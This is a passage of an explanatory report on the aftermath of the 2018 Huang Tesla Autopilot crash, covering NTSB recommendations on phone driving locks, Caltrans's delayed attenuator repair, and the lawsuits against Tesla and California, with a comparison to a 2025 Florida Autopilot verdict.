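In H-20-8, the Board also asked nine device makers to build a lock that disables distracting functions whenever a vehicle is moving, except in an emergency. It wanted the lock turned on by default in new devices and added to existing ones through major software updates. Sumwalt said the Board had first called for such technology more than nine years earlier.

The NTSB described the replies in its 2025 report on the Excelsior crash, in which a 17-year-old driver who had been texting killed a student waiting to board a school bus.

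| Company | Reply | Board's rating by July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Offers a driving mode, but the user must turn it on | Unacceptable since 2022; first rated acceptable |
| Google | Offers a voluntary "Do Not Disturb" feature | Unacceptable; first rated acceptable |
| Nokia | No longer made phones and could not change their settings | Closed in 2022 |
| HTC, Lenovo, LG, Motorola, Samsung, Sony | None | Unacceptable |

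The Board repeated the request in 2021 and again on 1 July 2025, when it published its *Safety Alert to U.S. Drivers*. The request was still open in March 2026.

Apple objected mainly that a phone cannot reliably detect whether its user is the driver or a passenger. Templeton had predicted this problem in 2020. He expected bus and taxi passengers to revolt, and thought drivers would lie to get around the lock. He also argued that a car with good distraction monitoring would make the lock unnecessary.

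The Board answered that the lock should be on by default and that passengers should opt out. *Modest use for iPhone 'Do Not Disturb' blocker*, published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, notes that iPhone users could already override the phone's driving mode by tapping "I'm not driving." The dispute is therefore mostly about the default setting, since passengers would need only a tap or two to unlock the phone.

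The default setting matters because most people don't change it. A 2020 study by the same institute found that only about 20 percent of phone users it surveyed had set the feature to come on automatically when they drove. A default lock would reach many of the others, but it would do less to stop a determined driver, who can tap the button meant for passengers. Someone who played a game on every commute might well have done so. Templeton's alternative is also limited, because a monitoring system in new cars wouldn't help people driving old ones.

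### Apple's staff policy and the workplace regulator

Apple received a second recommendation, as Huang's employer. EHS Today's *NTSB Examines Tesla's Autopilot Limitations Following Fatal Crash* (2020) reports that the Board asked the company to ban employees and contractors from using portable devices while driving, except in emergencies, if they were in a company vehicle, using a company-issued device or communicating about work. Huang's phone belonged to Apple, so such a ban would have covered playing a game on it, even during his commute.

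An Apple representative told the Board in an email, "We do not have a policy related to phone use and driving" (Fortune, 2020). Publicly, the company said, "We expect our employees to follow the law" (MacRumors, *NTSB Criticizes Apple After Fatal Tesla Autopilot Crash*, 2020). California law already restricted drivers' use of phones, including in cars with an autopilot mode.

That response does not address what a company ban would add. The Board considered a strong policy an effective way to prevent distracted driving, and the National Safety Council, a non-profit safety group, had urged employers for years to adopt one. Templeton thought employees would ignore a ban. An employer can discipline staff without waiting for the police to catch them, so a company rule can have some effect beyond the law's, but only if the employer enforces it. It is unclear whether Apple ever adopted the ban.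 The NTSB's *Distracted Driving* page, which the Board updated in March 2026, does not include the request among its priority recommendations.

Two recommendations to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, do appear there, and both were still open. H-20-5 asked OSHA to do more to make employers aware that they need strong phone policies, including by revising its "Guidelines for Employers to Reduce Motor Vehicle Crashes", according to EHS Daily Advisor (2020). H-20-6 asked it to take more enforcement action against employers who fail to address distracted driving, using the "general duty clause", which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards.

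Enforcement could put pressure on companies whose staff drive for work. It would probably have had less effect in Huang's case, because he was commuting in a private car and the clause concerns hazards at work.

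## The unrepaired barrier and the family's lawsuit

Huang hit the barrier because Autopilot steered in error and he was not paying attention. Another driver had survived hitting the same barrier at a higher speed eleven days earlier, but it had not been repaired before Huang's crash. The difference in outcome led the NTSB to criticise California's road maintenance in 2019, before it had named a cause for Huang's crash. His family sued both Tesla and the state.

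### From the Prius crash to the repair

The attenuator was a SmartCushion, which uses a hydraulic cylinder and a cable to adjust its stopping force to the vehicle's speed. At 10:30 pm on 12 March 2018, a Toyota Prius entered the gore area and crushed the attenuator at more than 75 mph, according to the NTSB's *Addressing Systemic Problems Related to the Timely Repair of Traffic Safety Hardware* (2019).

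The California Highway Patrol (CHP) attended the earlier crash that damaged the attenuator but did not report the damage to Caltrans, the state transportation department, as agreements between the two agencies required. Investigators checked three years of crash records for the site and found no other case of the CHP failing to report attenuator damage, so this was probably an isolated lapse.

Two Caltrans workers on patrol found the damage on 20 March and photographed it. Their supervisor told them to put up cones and barricades until he could find a replacement, but set no date for the repair. The local depot had no spare attenuator. A neighbouring depot had two, but Caltrans had reserved them for other sites, so he needed senior managers' approval. He was also short of staff, and his crew had to work 12-hour storm patrols on 21 and 22 March. He and the crew were off work on 23 March, the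 day of Huang's crash. He organised the job over the weekend, and Caltrans replaced the attenuator on 26 March.

The temporary measures were minimal. Just after Huang's crash, a barricade was lying on the ground in front of the attenuator. Two cones stood along the line between the gore area and the exit lane, on the side of the gore away from Huang's lane.

In a statement that ABC30 printed in full, Caltrans said it aimed to replace damaged attenuators within seven days or five business days of learning about them, and that storms could cause delays. It also said the replacement "was scheduled", but the NTSB found that nobody had set a date. Caltrans met its own target by replacing the attenuator six days after its workers found the damage, but by then the attenuator had been out of action for 14 days.

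Caltrans had other rules that might have shortened the delay. A 2015 policy memo required maintenance crews to respond immediately to every collision involving a safety device and each district to keep contractors on call for repairs its own staff could not make in time. The NTSB found no evidence in the maintenance records that contractors had ever repaired or replaced an attenuator.

### Earlier delays and the 2019 recommendation

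Caltrans had reason to treat this attenuator as a priority. Vehicles had hit it at least five times in the three years before Huang's crash, and it had needed more than twice as many repairs as any other left-exit attenuator in the nine-county district. Another vehicle hit its replacement on 20 May 2018. Yet Caltrans had been slower to repair it in the past than it was in March 2018:

| Site on US-101 | How long the damage lasted | Crash in the meantime |
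|---|---|---|
| Mountain View, 2015 | From more than 45 days before 14 November until 23 December | Fatal crash on 14 November |
| San Jose, 2015–16 | At least 44 days | Bus crash on 19 January 2016, two deaths |
| Mountain View, 2017 | January to April | None mentioned by the NTSB |
| Mountain View, 2018 | 12 to 26 March | Huang's crash |

The failure in San Jose was instead a missing reflective marker, which the earlier collision there had removed. The NTSB concluded that its absence helped cause the bus crash, which happened early on a rainy morning. It also found that Caltrans's system for tracking repairs was inadequate. In April 2017 it asked Caltrans for a system that would flag overdue repairs (H-17-4) and requested a reply within 90 days. Caltrans had not answered by 30 July 2019, 833 days later. The Board's chairman criticised Tesla for a slightly longer silence of 881 days.

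In recommendation H-19-13, the Board then asked the California State Transportation Agency, which oversees both Caltrans and the CHP, for a plan to guarantee timely repairs and measure whether state agencies met their deadlines. The Board published the request on 9 September 2019, while the crash investigation was still open. Robert Molloy, the head of its highway safety office, said it had acted early "in the interest of motorists' safety", according to Roads & Bridges' *NTSB issues recommendation report for traffic safety hardware in California* (2019).

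At first, Caltrans spokesman Matt Rocco said the agency was reviewing the report but declined to answer questions, according to the Palo Alto Daily Post's *Caltrans rebuked by federal safety agency over Tesla crash on 101*. By February 2020, he was describing steps the agency was implementing, according to FenderBender's *Tesla Crash Prompts New Safety Recommendations* (2020). It is unclear whether California ever adopted the performance measures the Board wanted.

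### Whether a working attenuator would have saved Huang

Investigators believed Huang would probably have survived if the attenuator had been working. The main published evidence for this is the comparison with the Prius. Data from that car's recorder showed that its driver experienced much lower forces than Huang, even though the Prius was travelling faster. The intact attenuator had slowed the Prius more gradually, which reduced the force on its driver.

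The physics is sound, but the comparison rests on only two crashes involving very different vehicles. Huang's Model X weighed roughly 2.5 tonnes, while a 2010 Prius weighs about 1.4 tonnes. Even at its lower speed, the Tesla carried about 50% more kinetic energy than the Prius. Caltrans described the attenuator as a Test Level 3 model, which standard crash tests evaluate at 62 mph. Huang hit it at about 71 mph, so the crash would have exceeded those test conditions even if the attenuator had been intact.

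The Prius driver's injuries were also more serious than some reports suggested. ABC7 News reported that he walked away, and Shepardson wrote that he had no major injuries, but the NTSB recorded a broken finger and a small tear in the inner lining of the aorta, the body's main artery. He survived, but the tear suggests the forces on him were still considerable.

The site's history gives the Board some further support. One of the earlier crashes into this attenuator, in November 2015, was fatal, and the attenuator was already not working at the time. But the sample is small, and the comparison doesn't account for differences in speed, vehicle or angle of impact.

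Caltrans disputed the point in the family's lawsuit, denying in 2020 that the attenuator was a substantial factor in Huang's death. In 2023 it asked to add a biomechanics expert, arguing that the Tesla's later collision with a Mazda raised new questions about when he suffered his fatal injuries. The family's law firms, Minami Tamaki and Walkup, Melodia, Kelly & Schoenberger, replied in *Plaintiffs' Opposition and Joinder to Tesla's Opposition to Caltrans' Motion* (2023) that Caltrans had no evidence that the first impact was not the fatal one. They later said that the trial judge had barred Caltrans from arguing that Huang would have died even with a working attenuator, so the jury did not hear this argument, the strongest challenge to the Board's view.

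The Board is probably right that a working attenuator would have reduced Huang's injuries, because the device is designed to absorb crash energy. The Board's view that he would have lived is a reasonable estimate, but the Prius crash alone does not establish it.

### The claims against Tesla and the state

Huang's wife, two children and parents filed *Huang v. Tesla* in Santa Clara County on 26 April 2019. Jurimatic's *Sz Huang et al vs Tesla Inc. et al*, a case summary, lists three claims against Tesla:

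- It was negligent in designing, testing and marketing the Model X, and gave inadequate warnings about the car's limits.
- The car was defective when it left Tesla's hands, and a safer design was feasible.
- Tesla knew, or should have known, of defects in Autopilot after the sale and failed to warn owners or fix them.

The family also claimed that the state had left public property in a dangerous condition and had failed in its legal duty to maintain the highway.

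The Cyprus Mail (2023) reported that Tesla denied liability and blamed Huang for playing a video game and disregarding the car's warnings. Tesla also argued that he had accepted the risk and that other parties were responsible.

But misuse by the driver would not necessarily have cleared Tesla of liability. One test in California law is whether a product performed as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect when "used or misused in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way". Consumers' expectations of Autopilot depended partly on what Tesla and Elon Musk had told them, so the family's lawyers wanted to question Musk under oath.

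### The order for Musk to testify

In February 2023, Judge Evette Pennypacker spared Musk from testifying for the time being. She told the family to try "less intrusive" methods and required Tesla to answer written questions, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Spared From Testifying — for Now — in Suit Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2023). Doris Cheng, a lawyer for the family, argued that only Musk could say whether data supported his public claims. Tesla's lawyer, Tom Branigan, said its engineers had already answered questions about Autopilot's development "from A to Z".

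In response to the written questions, Tesla would not confirm that some recordings of Musk were genuine, arguing that he was a frequent target of deepfakes (convincing fake videos). Pennypacker called this "deeply troubling" (Nayak and O'Kane, 2023, *Elon Musk's lawyers argue recordings of him touting Tesla Autopilot safety could be deepfakes*). She wrote that the argument would let famous people "simply say whatever they like in the public domain" and then avoid responsibility for it. Branigan replied that Tesla did not mean to suggest the videos were fake, only that such fakes existed.

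On 27 April 2023, Pennypacker ordered Musk to testify remotely for up to three hours. The family's lawyers could ask whether he was the person in each recording, such as one of a 2018 test drive with a CBS journalist, but not whether what he had said was true. The judge also refused to penalise Tesla over its other answers, finding that it had made efforts to respond and that the family sometimes just disliked the answers. The order helped the family get Musk's statements into evidence, but it did not give them the testimony about supporting data that Cheng had sought. It is unclear whether Musk was ever questioned.

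### The settlement

Tesla won two jury trials over Autopilot while the Huang case was pending. In April 2023, a Los Angeles jury rejected a claim by Justine Hsu, whose Model S had veered into the median of a city street (Nayak and Schneider, 2023, *Driver who claimed Tesla's Autopilot caused a crash that left her with facial injuries loses*). Later that year, Tesla won the first Autopilot trial over a death (Fortune, 2023).

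On 8 April 2024, with the trial about to begin, court filings showed that Tesla had settled with Huang's family. The filings did not disclose the terms, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Settles Over Fatal Autopilot Crash on Eve of Trial* (2024). Axios' *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot crash lawsuit* (2024) noted that it appeared to be the first Autopilot case Tesla had settled. Electrek reported that Tesla later reached another confidential settlement, over a 2023 crash in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a parked fire truck, killing the car's driver.

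A settlement is weak evidence of fault. Tesla may have feared losing, or may have wanted to keep Musk's statements and its internal documents out of a widely reported trial. After the settlement, its lawyers returned to court on 22 May for a motion to seal records, and the judge sealed several exhibits, according to the Santa Clara County Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2024).

On the day of the settlement, the judge took up Tesla's request for a ruling that it had settled in good faith, according to the minutes of the Santa Clara County Superior Court (2024). Under California law, such a ruling would protect Tesla if the state, the only remaining defendant, later tried to make it pay a share of the damages.

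### The rule against using the Board's reports

A federal statute, 49 U.S.C. 1154(b), prohibits the use of any part of a Board accident report in a civil suit for damages over the accident. The Board's regulations interpret this as covering its analysis and its statement of probable cause. Lawyers may still use investigators' factual reports, and investigators may testify about facts but may not give opinions on the cause. The rule leaves fault for the court to decide and lets companies cooperate with less fear that the Board's conclusions will be used against them.

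In the Huang case, the rule kept the family from showing jurors the finding that Caltrans had systemic maintenance problems, and kept Caltrans from showing them the finding that a phone game had probably distracted Huang. The family's lawyers still complained that information meant to be kept from jurors had come out. Minami Tamaki and Walkup, Melodia, Kelly & Schoenberger's *Plaintiffs' Motion to Cure the Defect Caused by Caltrans' Improper Argument* (2024) says that one witness brought up the video game, another mentioned the NTSB, and Tesla's settlement came up during jury selection.

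### The trial of Caltrans

Opening statements took place on 24 April 2024 before Judge Lori Pegg. According to the Santa Clara County Superior Court, the family's first witness was a Caltrans maintenance superintendent, and their exhibits included the 2015 repair memo and workers' photographs of the crushed attenuator from 20 March 2018. The family used Caltrans's documents to make many of the same points as the Board's 2019 report.

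Caltrans blamed the car and the driver. Its defence relied partly on the Autopilot error that the family had blamed on Tesla. In closing, the state's lawyer accepted that a drunk or careless driver might foreseeably hit the attenuator. But she argued that nobody could have foreseen a partially automated car that "purposely steers itself into a gore area" and speeds up while its driver does nothing.

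The family's lawyers objected that Caltrans's argument misstated the law, which required only that the kind of injury be foreseeable, not the exact way the accident happened. Pegg had already refused to give the jury a similar instruction, but she ruled that the family had objected too late and did not correct the argument in front of the jury.

The jury began deliberating on 22 May, and the court filed its verdict form on 28 May. Santa Clara County Superior Court's *Special Verdict Form* (2024) set out the questions in order, and told jurors to stop if certain answers ended the case:

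1. Was the property in a dangerous condition?
2. Did that condition create a reasonably foreseeable risk of this kind of injury?
3. Did Caltrans have notice of it for long enough to have protected against it?

Later questions covered whether the dangerous condition had helped cause Huang's death, whether Caltrans had acted reasonably, whether the car had failed to meet consumer expectations and whether Huang had been negligent. In the final question, jurors were to divide the fault among Caltrans, Tesla and Huang.

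The machine-read text of the scanned form shows a mark beside "no" at question 3 and no answers after it. On that reading, Caltrans won, and the jury never considered the car's design or Huang's conduct. The text does not preserve the answers to the first two questions, but jurors should have reached the third only if they answered "yes" to both. That would mean they rejected Caltrans's argument about foreseeability and decided the case on notice alone. The signature, date and blank answers fit this reading, but a scanned mark is weaker evidence than a judgment.

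Such a verdict would not contradict the Board. Under California law, what an agency should have discovered counts as well as what it knew, so the family could argue that Caltrans should have found the damage soon after 12 March. But Caltrans workers found the damage only three days before Huang died, and the question was about what Caltrans knew, not what the CHP knew. The CHP's failure to report the damage, which the Board criticised, may therefore have helped the state's defence.

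Jurimatic reports that a jury found for Tesla on 28 April 2024, but according to the court papers, Tesla had settled almost three weeks earlier and the trial against Caltrans was then in its first week of evidence. The site may have confused both the month and the defendant.

### A jury decides on Autopilot in Florida

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible for another Autopilot death and the driver, George McGee, 67 percent responsible, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The case, *Benavides v. Tesla*, arose from a 2019 crash in Florida, where a Model S hit a parked car at a T-junction, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

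The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) reported that the jury put the harm to Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million and the harm to Angulo at $70 million. Tesla's 33 percent share of that $129 million came to about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

The Florida verdict shows that a jury can blame the driver for most of a crash and still find Tesla liable for Autopilot's design, which is close to how the NTSB divided responsibility in Mountain View. But Huang was the driver, whereas the Florida victims were bystanders, so if a California jury had divided the fault in the same way, the court would have cut his family's damages by two-thirds. The Florida crash also happened at a junction, while Huang was on a motorway where Tesla allowed Autosteer. Marquette University Law School warned at the time that an appeal might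 overturn or reduce the Florida award.
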